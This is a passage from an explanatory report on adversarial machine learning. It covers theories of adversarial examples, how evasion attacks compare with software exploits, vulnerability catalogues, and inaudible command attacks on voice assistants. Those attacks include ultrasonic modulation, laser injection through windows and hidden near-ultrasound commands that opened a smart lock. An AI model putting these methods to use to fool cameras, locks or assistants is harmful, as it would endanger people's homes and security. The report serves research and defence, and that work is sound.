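| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
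| Altered, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule makes the test harder because everything a person can see in the training pictures is matched with the wrong label. A network that learned to call cat-shaped things "deer" would misclassify ordinary cats. The second network still recognised many real deer, so the perturbations that had turned cats into "deer" must have contained something typical of deer.

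In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the data in the opposite way. They took a network they had trained to resist attacks and rebuilt every training picture to keep mainly the features that network responds to. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures had 85.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 48.2% robust accuracy against a perturbation half as large as the one above. A network trained on the original pictures had 4.5% robust accuracy.

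This account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the better a design learned from the mislabelled pictures, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled it.

### The published replies

The journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each independently reproduced the mislabelled-image result. The disagreement was about what the result means.

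In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. The results with random labels confirmed this, as a simple model limited to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the animal photographs, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) With the fixed rule, the same model scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% total under the fixed rule is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% under random labels.

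Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without any perturbations. He trained a network briefly, then labeled the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on those pictures was 49.7% accurate on ordinary pictures. Wallace concluded that a network's mistakes carry information about everything it has learned, and that a second network can recover some of it. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this supports their view, because whatever the second network learns from the first has to be useful on real photographs.

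Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network but not ten others of the same design. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations with the fixed rule learned nothing useful and scored 2.5% on ordinary pictures, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD perturbations of the same maximum size.

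Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The network had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the training labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple rule still gives the right answer when each pixel changes by up to 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

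In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that adversarial examples can also come from such quirks and said they had never meant to rule this out. The source of an example matters to a burglar who designs a patch on one detector and wears it in front of another. The patch has to transfer to the second detector, and Nakkiran's results link transfer to useful features.

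### Rare errors in many dimensions

Under a geometric explanation, a small rate of ordinary error in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples, regardless of features or training. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a PGD attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

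Their theorem covers any model that gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is 2.33, and in 500 dimensions the distance is about 0.10. In three dimensions, errors gathered in a single cap covering 1% of the sphere would be about 1.2 away on average. The difference arises because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly that far.

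The theorem assumes that data is spread evenly over a sphere and that distances are measured in a straight line. Photographs aren't distributed like that. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images and was, on average, 6.59 away from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. If high-dimensional geometry were the only constraint, the errors could have been about five times as far away.

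Errors under random noise predict the distance better. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start from a linear model, for which

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

if σ is the strength of the noise on each value and μ is now the error rate under that noise. With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. The formula is exact only for linear models, but several image networks had their nearest known errors at roughly the distance it predicts.

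For models of any kind, Ford and colleagues use an older theorem about Gaussian noise. It limits how far a typical noisy copy of a picture can be from an error, but not how far the clean picture can be. Ilyas and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why networks do badly on noisy pictures. Their own account offers a possible reason, because noise would obscure faint patterns first, and the two explanations fit together well.

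### Learning to be robust can take more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a robust classifier can need many more training examples than an accurate one. In its theorem, two classes scatter around opposite points, following the same bell curve in each of d dimensions, and an attacker can change each of the d input values by at most ε. At a suitable level of scatter, a single labelled example is enough to get the error rate down to 1%. To keep errors rare under attack, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with ε²√d. Increasing d from 10,000 to a million multiplies that number by about ten.

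Weights learned from one example contain a lot of random error. On ordinary inputs the effects of these errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose changes to the input that make them all add up. Averaging over more examples shrinks the errors.

The result depends heavily on the kind of data. If every pixel is either black or white, a classifier can remove a small perturbation by rounding each pixel back to black or white, and robust learning then needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, unlike colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, a network trained against attacks fitted its training pictures even when they were attacked, but correctly classified only 47% of new pictures under attack.

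Ilyas and colleagues see the extra need for data as a consequence of their theory, because a network that ignores fragile patterns gets less information from each example. However, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for similarly simple distributions that more data can widen the gap in ordinary error between robustly trained and standard models before eventually narrowing it.

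### When accuracy and robustness conflict

No amount of data helps if the robust patterns are themselves imperfect. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with one robust input, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak input averages +η for one class and −η for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

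With 10,000 weak inputs and η at 0.03, each input alone is right about 51% of the time, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves every input by 0.06 makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the robust input is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the robust input matches the label with probability p, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

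pδ / (1 − p)

against an attacker who can change each input by 2η or more. With p at 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 99.9% has at most 1.9%. The conflict disappears if p is 1.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also robust to every change smaller than r. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes they constructed overlap.

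Household pictures may fit the second assumption better, since people still recognise a person in a slightly altered frame. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks. The last few percentage points of those models' accuracy may come from patterns that an attacker can reverse.

### Crowded features and other recent ideas

Two 2025 papers, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The second paper gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image network that chooses among 1,000 labels using 512 numbers. The directions that represent different features can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the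 readings of others.

Suppose each of 30 other features, when fully active, lowers the reading for "person" by 0.1. An ordinary picture of somebody on a path might fully activate "person" and two of the others, for a reading of 0.8. An attacker who activates all 30 at a strength of 0.4 lowers the reading to −0.2. Natural pictures rarely contain such combinations, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Interference alone doesn't obviously explain how a network could learn to recognize real deer from altered pictures of cats, so it may well operate alongside non-robust features.

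*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that inputs with more dimensions make both untargeted and targeted attacks easier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the high dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one concept. It proposes reducing this dimensionality to remove adversarial examples.

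### Could a classifier be free of adversarial examples?

None of these theorems proves that adversarial examples are unavoidable for real images. The geometric ones apply to data spread widely through many dimensions, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found from real image collections that this geometric effect isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if much of the data lies in a very small part of the input space. Natural pictures plausibly meet that condition, since a random arrangement of pixels almost always looks like static. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

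Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training example, but ordinary training doesn't require this. Better data and less memorising would remove some errors, but a network will remain open to attack if it still relies on patterns that are useful for classification but easily disrupted. Developers therefore have to specify which changes shouldn't affect the label. For a camera that recognises residents, they might decide that faint grain in the picture must never change the label, but a slightly different face must. Training the network to meet these requirements may reduce its accuracy somewhat.

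## How does fooling a classifier differ from exploiting a software flaw?

A software exploit makes a device do something its developers never meant to allow, whereas an evasion attack causes its classifier to give a wrong answer while the device works as they built it. An attacker could try both on the same camera.

### A memory error and a patterned jacket

Imagine a camera whose login page sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a username. The code copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. An attacker sends 200 bytes, and the surplus overwrites the neighbouring memory, including the address where the processor should continue once the copying is done. If the attacker has chosen those bytes well, the processor continues at instructions that the attacker supplied, and the attacker controls the camera. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. (Many devices have protections that make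 the last step harder.)

The same camera has a detector that sends an alert when its score for "person" is above 0.5. A person on the path normally scores 0.9. A second attacker buys the same camera, computes a pattern that lowers the score to 0.3, and prints it on a jacket.

| | Buffer overflow | Patterned jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | The login page | The lens |
| Access needed | A network connection to the camera | A place in the camera's view |
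| Rule broken | Only the owner may control the camera | People on the path should set off an alert |
| Traces left | Perhaps a crash, odd connections or changed files | Perhaps a clear video, but no alert |
| Testing | Send overlong usernames, read the code | Run attacks and count the errors |
| Repair | Check the length | Retrain the detector, or rely on it less |
| Spread | Automatic, to every reachable camera with the same code | One visit at a time, though the pattern may work on other makes |

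*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". An overflow that bypasses a login page violates the explicit policy that the page enforces. The policy is harder to identify when someone wears a jacket that stops a camera from recognising them as a person. Nobody needs permission to walk up a path in such a jacket, so it violates only the owner's unspoken expectation that the camera will report people. The definition covers this, but it might also cover hiding from the camera behind a large umbrella.

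The two attacks also leave evidence in different places. An overflow may show up in the logs, if the camera or the router keeps any. The jacket leaves nothing there because nobody logged in. If the camera records all the time, the owner has a clear video of the intruder. If it records only when the detector finds a person, there may be no video at all. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, makes the general point that defenders are less likely to detect attacks that need little or no access to their systems.

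A tester can find the overflow by sending longer and longer usernames. Once the developer adds a length check, anyone who reads the code can confirm that no overlong username will get through. Testers of a detector usually have to try attacks and count how many succeed, and the result holds only for the attacks they tried. A stronger attack may find more errors, as Mądry and colleagues saw when they gave PGD more steps. Software testers can rarely prove that a whole program has no bugs either, but they can show that a particular bug is fixed.

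The length check may be a single line of code, and it does not affect anyone with an ordinary username. Spring and colleagues would call it a fix, because it removes the vulnerable code. They use "mitigation" for measures that reduce the harm without removing the cause. The manufacturer could add pictures of the jacket to the training data and retrain the detector. That might stop this jacket, but the attacker can buy an updated camera and compute another pattern, and the new detector may be worse at recognising people in ordinary clothes. Retraining is therefore closer to a mitigation.

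An attacker can exploit an overflow remotely, with a program that tries it on every camera of that model it finds online, much as the attacker described earlier tried a list of passwords on thousands of cameras. To use the jacket, someone has to go to each house. But the weakness the jacket exploits can be more widespread than a bug, because an adversarial example may also fool cameras that share none of the code. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, warns of "monocultures", in which many products rely on one supplier's AI model, so an attack that works on the model works on all of them.

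The overflow also gives an attacker far more than the jacket does. An attacker who controls the camera can watch the rooms, stop the recording and perhaps reach other devices on the home network, while the jacket only stops an alert about the person wearing it.

### Four general differences

In July 2022, security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials met at a workshop to discuss flaws in AI systems. The workshop report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), lists four ways in which these flaws differ from those in traditional software.

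The first is dependence on training data. A model's weak spots come from a complex interaction between the data and the training algorithm, so developers can rarely predict them before training is complete. By contrast, a reviewer could spot the missing length check before the camera was switched on. Programmers can also stop many malicious inputs by keeping data strictly separate from instructions, but Musser and colleagues note that this standard defense doesn't generally carry over to AI. The picture of the jacket contains no hidden instruction to strip out, and every pixel has a legitimate brightness value.

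The second difference is that models are often harder to repair. Retraining can be expensive and can make a model worse at its ordinary work, and it rarely comes with a guarantee that it won't introduce new flaws. Some flaws may be impossible to repair. Even defining a repaired model is hard, since some formal definitions turned out not to guarantee that the original flaw was gone. Musser and colleagues say, however, that repair may be easier when the flaw lies in how a model interacts with other parts of a system, because filtering the inputs may then be enough.

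AI flaws can also be short-lived or local. A company that retrains its model every week may accidentally remove one weak spot and create another. A doorbell that learns the faces of one household differs slightly from the doorbell next door, so an attack or a defence that works on one may fail on the other. Local variation matters less for a camera with the same parameters in every unit sold, which is the situation behind Comiter's worry about monocultures. A single product can combine both situations if it uses a shared detector to find the face and a locally adjusted part to recognise it.

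Finally, it is less clear what counts as a flaw in an AI system than in conventional software. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder, which is difficult to distinguish from an attack. For software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which assigns standard identification numbers to publicly known flaws, counts something as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. With AI, it may be unclear who the owner is, because one company may have built the general model, another may have adapted it for cameras, and a third may sell the camera.

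### Vulnerability note VU#425163

Catalogues of software flaws match products to their flaws. Spring and colleagues describe how a scanner that finds a web server running Apache 2.2.31 can look up that version, find the flaw CVE-2017-9788 and advise an update. About 140,000 flaws had CVE numbers by August 2020. Most of the widely discussed flaws are mistakes in a product's code, like the overflow. Flaws in how someone has set up a product, such as a weak password, often have no CVE number.

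On 19 March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published note VU#425163 on misclassification by neural networks trained with gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss. According to the note, an attacker who can influence the inputs can force such a network into arbitrary misclassifications. This took from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware. CERT/CC classed the problem as "a vulnerability in the algorithm", so every product that uses the algorithm has the vulnerability.

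The note gives three examples:

- An attacker who can choose an audio clip can make speech recognition transcribe it as any text they like.
- Specially made glasses frames can make face recognition identify the wearer as a person of the attacker's choice.
- In March 2019, researchers used stickers on a closed road to make a Tesla's Autopilot change lanes. Similar attacks in January 2020 used projected images instead.

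In its note, CERT/CC said it was "currently unaware of a specific practical solution". It recommended adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, along with other layers of protection around the model. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee safety. CERT/CC also warned that defences which only preprocess the input or hide the gradient fail against an attacker who knows about them.

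The note names no vendor, and CERT/CC notified none, because the note describes a general problem rather than a particular case. Its severity score of 0 doesn't mean that CERT/CC considered the flaw harmless, since all six basic components of the score, such as how an attacker reaches the system and how much damage follows, are blank. A single score would have been hard to justify anyway, because the same misclassification is a nuisance in a camera that sorts video clips and a serious danger in one that unlocks a door.

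Some of the note's wording goes beyond the evidence. It describes these networks as always open to manipulation by anyone who can interact with them, but no theorem about adversarial examples proves this for real images. Its formal definition lets the attacker choose any wrong label and doesn't specify ε, the size of the change. If ε could be arbitrarily small, the definition would fail for most inputs. For example, the movement detector with 400 inputs keeps its label until every input has changed by 0.0375. Gradient descent can't be the whole cause, since decision trees, which don't need it, misclassified many images in Papernot and colleagues' transfer experiments. CERT/CC acknowledges that other kinds of machine learning can also fail, but leaves them out of the note.

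A camera owner can do very little with VU#425163. There is no product to look up and no safe version to install, and the owner often can't find out whether the camera is affected, because companies tend not to disclose which learning algorithms they use. The CVE rules could in principle cover such a flaw. They allow one number for a whole communications protocol if there is no safe way to use it, and there is a CVE number for a weakness in MD5, an algorithm once common in cryptography. But programs that relied on MD5 could switch to a stronger algorithm, whereas a CVE number for neural networks would apply to an enormous range of products that have no such replacement.

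Seven months earlier, CERT/CC had dealt with a similar flaw in a single product. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes how the security company Skylight Cyber got malicious files past antivirus software that relied on a neural network, just by adding certain strings of text to the end of each file. Skylight Cyber reported that this worked on about 85% of the malicious files it tested, while Cylance found 50% in its own tests. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and three days later sent out an automatic update that removed the inputs most open to tampering and added checks for manipulation. *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, directed users to the update.

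The ordinary process seemed to work here. The note named a product, the date before which it was vulnerable and an update to install. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated", but CERT/CC expected that the inputs still in use would almost certainly be enough for attackers to fool the classifier. CERT/CC based this on experience with other neural networks and reported no test of the updated product. The flaw has no CVE number, and its severity score was again left blank, at 0.

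### Where AI flaws appear in the catalogues in 2026

Adversarial perturbations have had their own entry, *CWE-1039*, in the main list of weakness types since 2018. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that leads the CVE programme, last revised the entry in April 2026. It covers products that use machine learning to recognise images, sounds or other complex inputs, don't handle manipulated ones properly, and use the result for a security decision. Its suggested countermeasures include input transformations, which CERT/CC had dismissed as a defence against attackers who know about them, and defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated on every image they tested.

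Few reported flaws carry this label. GCVE's *CWE-1039* page listed three in February 2026. One is a fault in how Cisco's Snort software inspects file transfers, and its description mentions no trained model. Another let users of a chatbot obtain other people's login details by manipulating its prompts. Only the third is clearly an evasion attack on a classifier.

That third case is the CVE Program's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025). Windows Hello lets people sign in to a computer with their face or fingerprint, and adversarial perturbations could make it accept the wrong person. The attacker needed local access but no account. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 5.1 out of 10, listed the vulnerable versions of Windows and released an official fix. An evasion flaw can therefore go through the normal process if it affects a named product, undermines a clear security decision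 and has an owner who takes responsibility for it. The public record doesn't include details of how the attack worked or what Microsoft changed, so the update may have blocked one method or made recognition more robust in general.

The label misses many cases. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 0.52% of them, roughly 670, involved attacks on AI models in a broad sense, while 1.05% were traditional flaws in the software and components used to build AI systems. Even so, coverage has grown since September 2022, when Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a flaw in a machine learning model. In that case, attackers could copy an email filter and use the copy to work out how to get spam past the original. Prompt injection now gets more attention than perturbations. CIRCL, Luxembourg's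 computer incident response centre, listed 32 flaws under the prompt injection label in late November 2026.

Specialist catalogues cover some of what the main ones leave out. The AI Vulnerability Database lists the Cylance attack as an adversarial example. The database had only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

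Some experts think CVE numbers are the wrong tool for flaws in models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that machine learning in general is susceptible to adversarial inputs, so a number for each model would only repeat this without helping anyone fix anything. NVIDIA would instead assign the number to the application that gives attackers unrestricted access or acts on the model's output without checks, though it might make an exception for deliberately poisoned models. A draft guide that the CVE Board (2025) discussed in October 2025 also attributed most problems to applications. The distinction matters less in practice for a home camera, because the customer buys the model, application and hardware as one product. If a fooled detector can unlock a door, the manufacturer can be responsible for the application whether or not anyone blames the model.

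In 2026 the people who run these catalogues have been dealing with a different AI problem, the number of ordinary software bugs that AI now finds. At a CVE Program forum on the subject in July, participants described growing workloads at every stage, from checking reports to repairing products (CVE Program, 2026). In August NIST asked for advice on modernising the US National Vulnerability Database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

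Someone who discovers a pattern that fools a popular doorbell may not know whom to tell. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Those that did were less consistent about accepting reports of flaws in the models themselves. Normally a researcher tells the company privately and keeps quiet until there is an update, but if no update is possible, the waiting period has no natural end. The workshop that Musser and colleagues describe reached no consensus on what to do in that case. One participant thought it called for more secrecy because publication would only help attackers, while another thought it called for less because users need to know about a permanent weakness to protect themselves.

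### Is this a new kind of attack?

Comiter argued in 2019 that attacks on AI are "fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks". Conventional flaws generally come from programmer or user mistakes that someone can find and correct. A model's weakness comes from the way it learns patterns from data, so it can remain even if the code has no bugs and nobody has tampered with the data. The attacker doesn't have to hack anything and may not need a computer during the attack, so strong passwords offer no protection. Comiter accepts that the two kinds of attack can help each other. A thief who breaks into a company's network and steals its model can compute adversarial examples far more easily, and good conventional security makes such a theft harder.

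There is also a strong case that the two don't differ in kind. Spammers were evading filters two decades ago, and Comiter's own analogy is older still, comparing these attacks to the inflatable tanks the Allies used to mislead German reconnaissance before the Normandy landings. Musser and colleagues say they don't see deep learning flaws as different in kind from other vulnerabilities, including those in older machine learning models. Their definition of a vulnerability already covers design decisions and unexpected interactions as well as coding errors. Conventional flaws can also be hard to fix, and system administrators sometimes leave vulnerable software running because updating it is too difficult. The workshop participants concluded that the differences were real but didn't justify a separate set of procedures.

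Comiter's explanation of the cause fits what researchers have since learned about adversarial examples. But the claim that nothing can be fixed is too broad for individual products, since Cylance and Microsoft both released updates against specific attacks. Ordinary risk management also still applies. A household can ask what would happen if the camera missed somebody, or decide not to let it unlock the door, without understanding how neural networks work.

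### Signal injection and false data injection

Some attacks share features with both the overflow and the jacket. Asking whether a perfect classifier would also have been fooled can help locate the fault. A perfect detector would recognise the person in the jacket, so the fault is in the actual detector. If an attacker makes a thermometer in a warm room report 5 °C, even perfect software will turn on the boiler, so the fault is in the sensor or the connection that carries its readings.

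As with the jacket, an attacker using signal injection needs to be within range and doesn't log in to anything. But signal injection corrupts the measurement itself, so even a continuous recording may be false. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) studies a case that also involves a classifier, and distinguishes this attack from showing the camera a mask or a printed face. Its tests used pictures of faces re-photographed from a laptop screen instead of live people, to keep conditions the same, so the results apply most directly to that laboratory setup. Manufacturers may be able to reduce such interference with shielding or better circuits, without retraining the classifier.

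False data injection begins like the overflow, with a break-in to a device or its communications, and it can leave similar traces. An attacker who falsely reports that a room is freezing needs no knowledge of machine learning, but one who uses gradients to choose slight changes to several readings is carrying out an evasion attack with values that never came from a sensor. Encrypting and authenticating the readings would stop both attacks if the attacker can only intercept the connection. It would not stop signal injection, because the sensor would encrypt the false measurement just as it would a true one.

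## Can disguised or inaudible sounds command a home voice assistant?

Yes, they can, at least in researchers' tests on devices that were on sale at the time. Since 2017, several teams have used two methods to make voice assistants act on commands that nobody in the room could hear. Signal injection exploits the microphone by using ultrasound or laser light to make it output a signal for speech that nobody has spoken, which the recognition model then transcribes correctly. Adversarial audio exploits the recognition model, which transcribes an accurately recorded hiss or song as a command.

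Researchers have mostly tested signal injection on finished products, but much of the recent work on adversarial audio uses models that anyone can download and sound files that are never played aloud.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz (20,000 vibrations per second), and most adults hear little above 16 kHz. A smart speaker filters out higher frequencies before its software receives the sound, so an ultrasonic command ought to disappear. It can survive because a microphone doesn't respond in exact proportion to the sound that reaches it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the response as

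output = A·s + B·s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. The attacker uses a recorded command m to vary the loudness of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft)

All the frequencies in s are close to f, so nobody hears it, and the filter removes the first term of the output. The squared term works out as

B·s² = ½B(1 + m)² + ½B(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

The second part lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency, so the filter removes it too. The first part multiplies out to ½B + B·m + ½B·m². The ½B term is constant and makes no sound, but B·m is the original command, back at the frequencies of ordinary speech, so the filter lets it through as it would a real voice.

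If the "command" is a pure 400 Hz tone and f is 30 kHz, the air carries 29.6, 30 and 30.4 kHz, and the microphone adds the difference, 400 Hz. The leftover term ½B·m² adds a distortion tone at 800 Hz, a quarter as strong as the 400 Hz tone. Real circuits can distort the sound much more. On a Nexus 7 tablet, some ultrasonic frequencies produced overtones louder than the tone itself, and speech recognition failed.

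### DolphinAttack: ultrasound at close range

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 products, mostly phones and computers, along with an Amazon Echo and a car. They counted a command as successful only if the device transcribed every word correctly. The Echo woke up and transcribed a command to open a back door from 1.65 metres away, but this does not show that a door opened. The longest successful distance for any device was 1.75 metres, and several phones had to be within 20 centimetres.

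These distances come from tests in a fairly quiet room, using laboratory equipment with a powerful ultrasonic loudspeaker. A portable version built around a phone and a small amplifier reached 27 centimetres. Noise also made longer commands unreliable. An Apple Watch recognised a four-word command every time with simulated office noise, but 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise.

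The results depended more on each device's microphone and circuits than on its speech recognition software. Different iPhone models running Siri had very different ranges, while two iPhones of the same model behaved alike. An attacker could therefore learn a lot by buying the same model as the victim's, as with cameras.

### Light Commands: a laser through the window

More power doesn't extend the range of ultrasound very far. The attacker's loudspeaker also has a squared term in its response, so at high volume the command becomes audible. One team partly avoided this by splitting the signal among 61 loudspeakers, and reached about 7.6 metres in open space. Later, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), who describe that limit in *Light Commands*, reached much greater distances with a laser.

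Their method varies the brightness of the beam to match a recorded voice. When the beam enters the small hole above a microphone, the microphone produces an electrical signal as if it had picked up the sound. To find out why, the researchers opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. Light on the chip gave the strongest signal, probably because it caused small currents there. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped this, but light on the membrane still had an effect, which they attribute to tiny vibrations.

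Researchers used lasers to send voice commands to 17 products, including smart speakers, a thermostat and a camera. They counted an attack as successful if the device correctly recognised each of four commands three times in a row. (One device kept missing the word "laser", so they left out the command containing it.) With 5 milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus responded from 110 metres away, the length of the longest corridor available. An EcoBee thermostat responded from 70 metres. Phones needed a stronger laser, of 60 milliwatts, even at 5 to 10 metres.

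In the corridor tests, the target stood on a tripod with its microphone facing the beam. The researchers also tried a more realistic setup, aiming the beam from a bell tower at a Google Home standing upright on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away. The commands got through a closed double-glazed window, at night and in some wind.

The attack fails if anything opaque blocks the beam, and it usually needs precise aim. It can also stop working suddenly as the distance grows. A Google Home Mini, which has fabric over its microphones, recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres and none at 27. Moving the speaker away from the window would prevent this attack in many homes.

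### NUIT: commands from the victim's own television

In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (2023), Xia, Chen and Xu showed that an attacker may not need special equipment or to be near the house. Ordinary loudspeakers can play sounds up to about 22 kHz, including a narrow band that most adults barely hear. An attacker could use that band to hide a command in a video, app or web page, and the victim's own television or computer would play it. The squared term in the microphone's response recovers the command, as in DolphinAttack.

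The command can come from the device under attack or from another one nearby. Of 17 products, 10 were vulnerable to a command from their own loudspeaker and 16 to one from a separate device. Using the device's own loudspeaker is harder because an assistant turns it down or off after detecting the wake word. The fastest assistant did so after 0.77 seconds, so the attacker has to fit the rest of the command into that time. An attack using a Spanish command failed because the command lasted two seconds even at high speed.

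How far a command carries depends mainly on the loudspeaker. Most of the phones tested had to be within a few centimetres of a smart speaker. A Samsung television could command a first-generation Echo Dot from 3.5 metres and a Google Home from 3.2 metres, distances that fit inside an ordinary living room, with success rates of at least 80%. But the volume has to be fairly high, other sounds in the soundtrack interfere, and some young people may hear the signal. Some compressed audio formats discard the highest frequencies, and the attack on Siri failed with those formats.

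Xia and colleagues also tested a complete attack on their own devices. A web page on an iMac played silent commands to an LG phone running Google Assistant, and the phone opened a smart lock.

The iPhone 6 Plus resisted both versions, and it had resisted DolphinAttack almost completely. Its weak amplifier explains why. The amplifier responds in proportion to the sound up to 115 decibels, compared with 73 for the iPhone X, so B in the formula is close to zero at ordinary volumes. Zhang and colleagues had cited this phone as an example for microphone design, but the same amplifier makes it poor at picking up quiet speech. When the NUIT researchers played an ordinary command softly from 30 centimetres away, the phone woke 45% of the time and never recognised the command correctly. An iPhone X and an iPhone XR recognised it correctly every time.

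### Adversarial audio: a target sentence

Adversarial audio doesn't depend on how the microphone responds to ultrasound or light. The attacker searches for an ordinary sound that the recognition model mishears in a particular way. Such a model writes its output in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a target sentence with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the attacker looks for a sound x that makes

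p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

as large as possible, subject to a limit ε on loudness. If the target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, the product is only 0.0008, and the model will almost never write the sentence. The gradient then tells the attacker how to change each number in the sound, and most of the push goes towards raising the third probability. A two-second clip typically has 32,000 numbers to adjust. The method is much like PGD on a picture, except that the attacker needs a whole sequence of outputs instead of one label.

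In 2018, Carlini and Wagner published an attack on speech recognition that used disguised audio. It altered complete recordings, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model. *CommanderSong*, from the same year, hid commands in music that an attacker could spread online. Xia and colleagues point out that the added signal is audible and sounds like noise, so a careful listener might notice it in a quiet room. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) used sound played aloud to attack commercial devices whose models the attackers couldn't inspect.

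Speech models have changed a lot since then. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) warn that a weakness found in one generation of models doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. The older results therefore don't show whether an assistant on sale today would obey the same songs.

### Why echoes and noise spoil a simple attack

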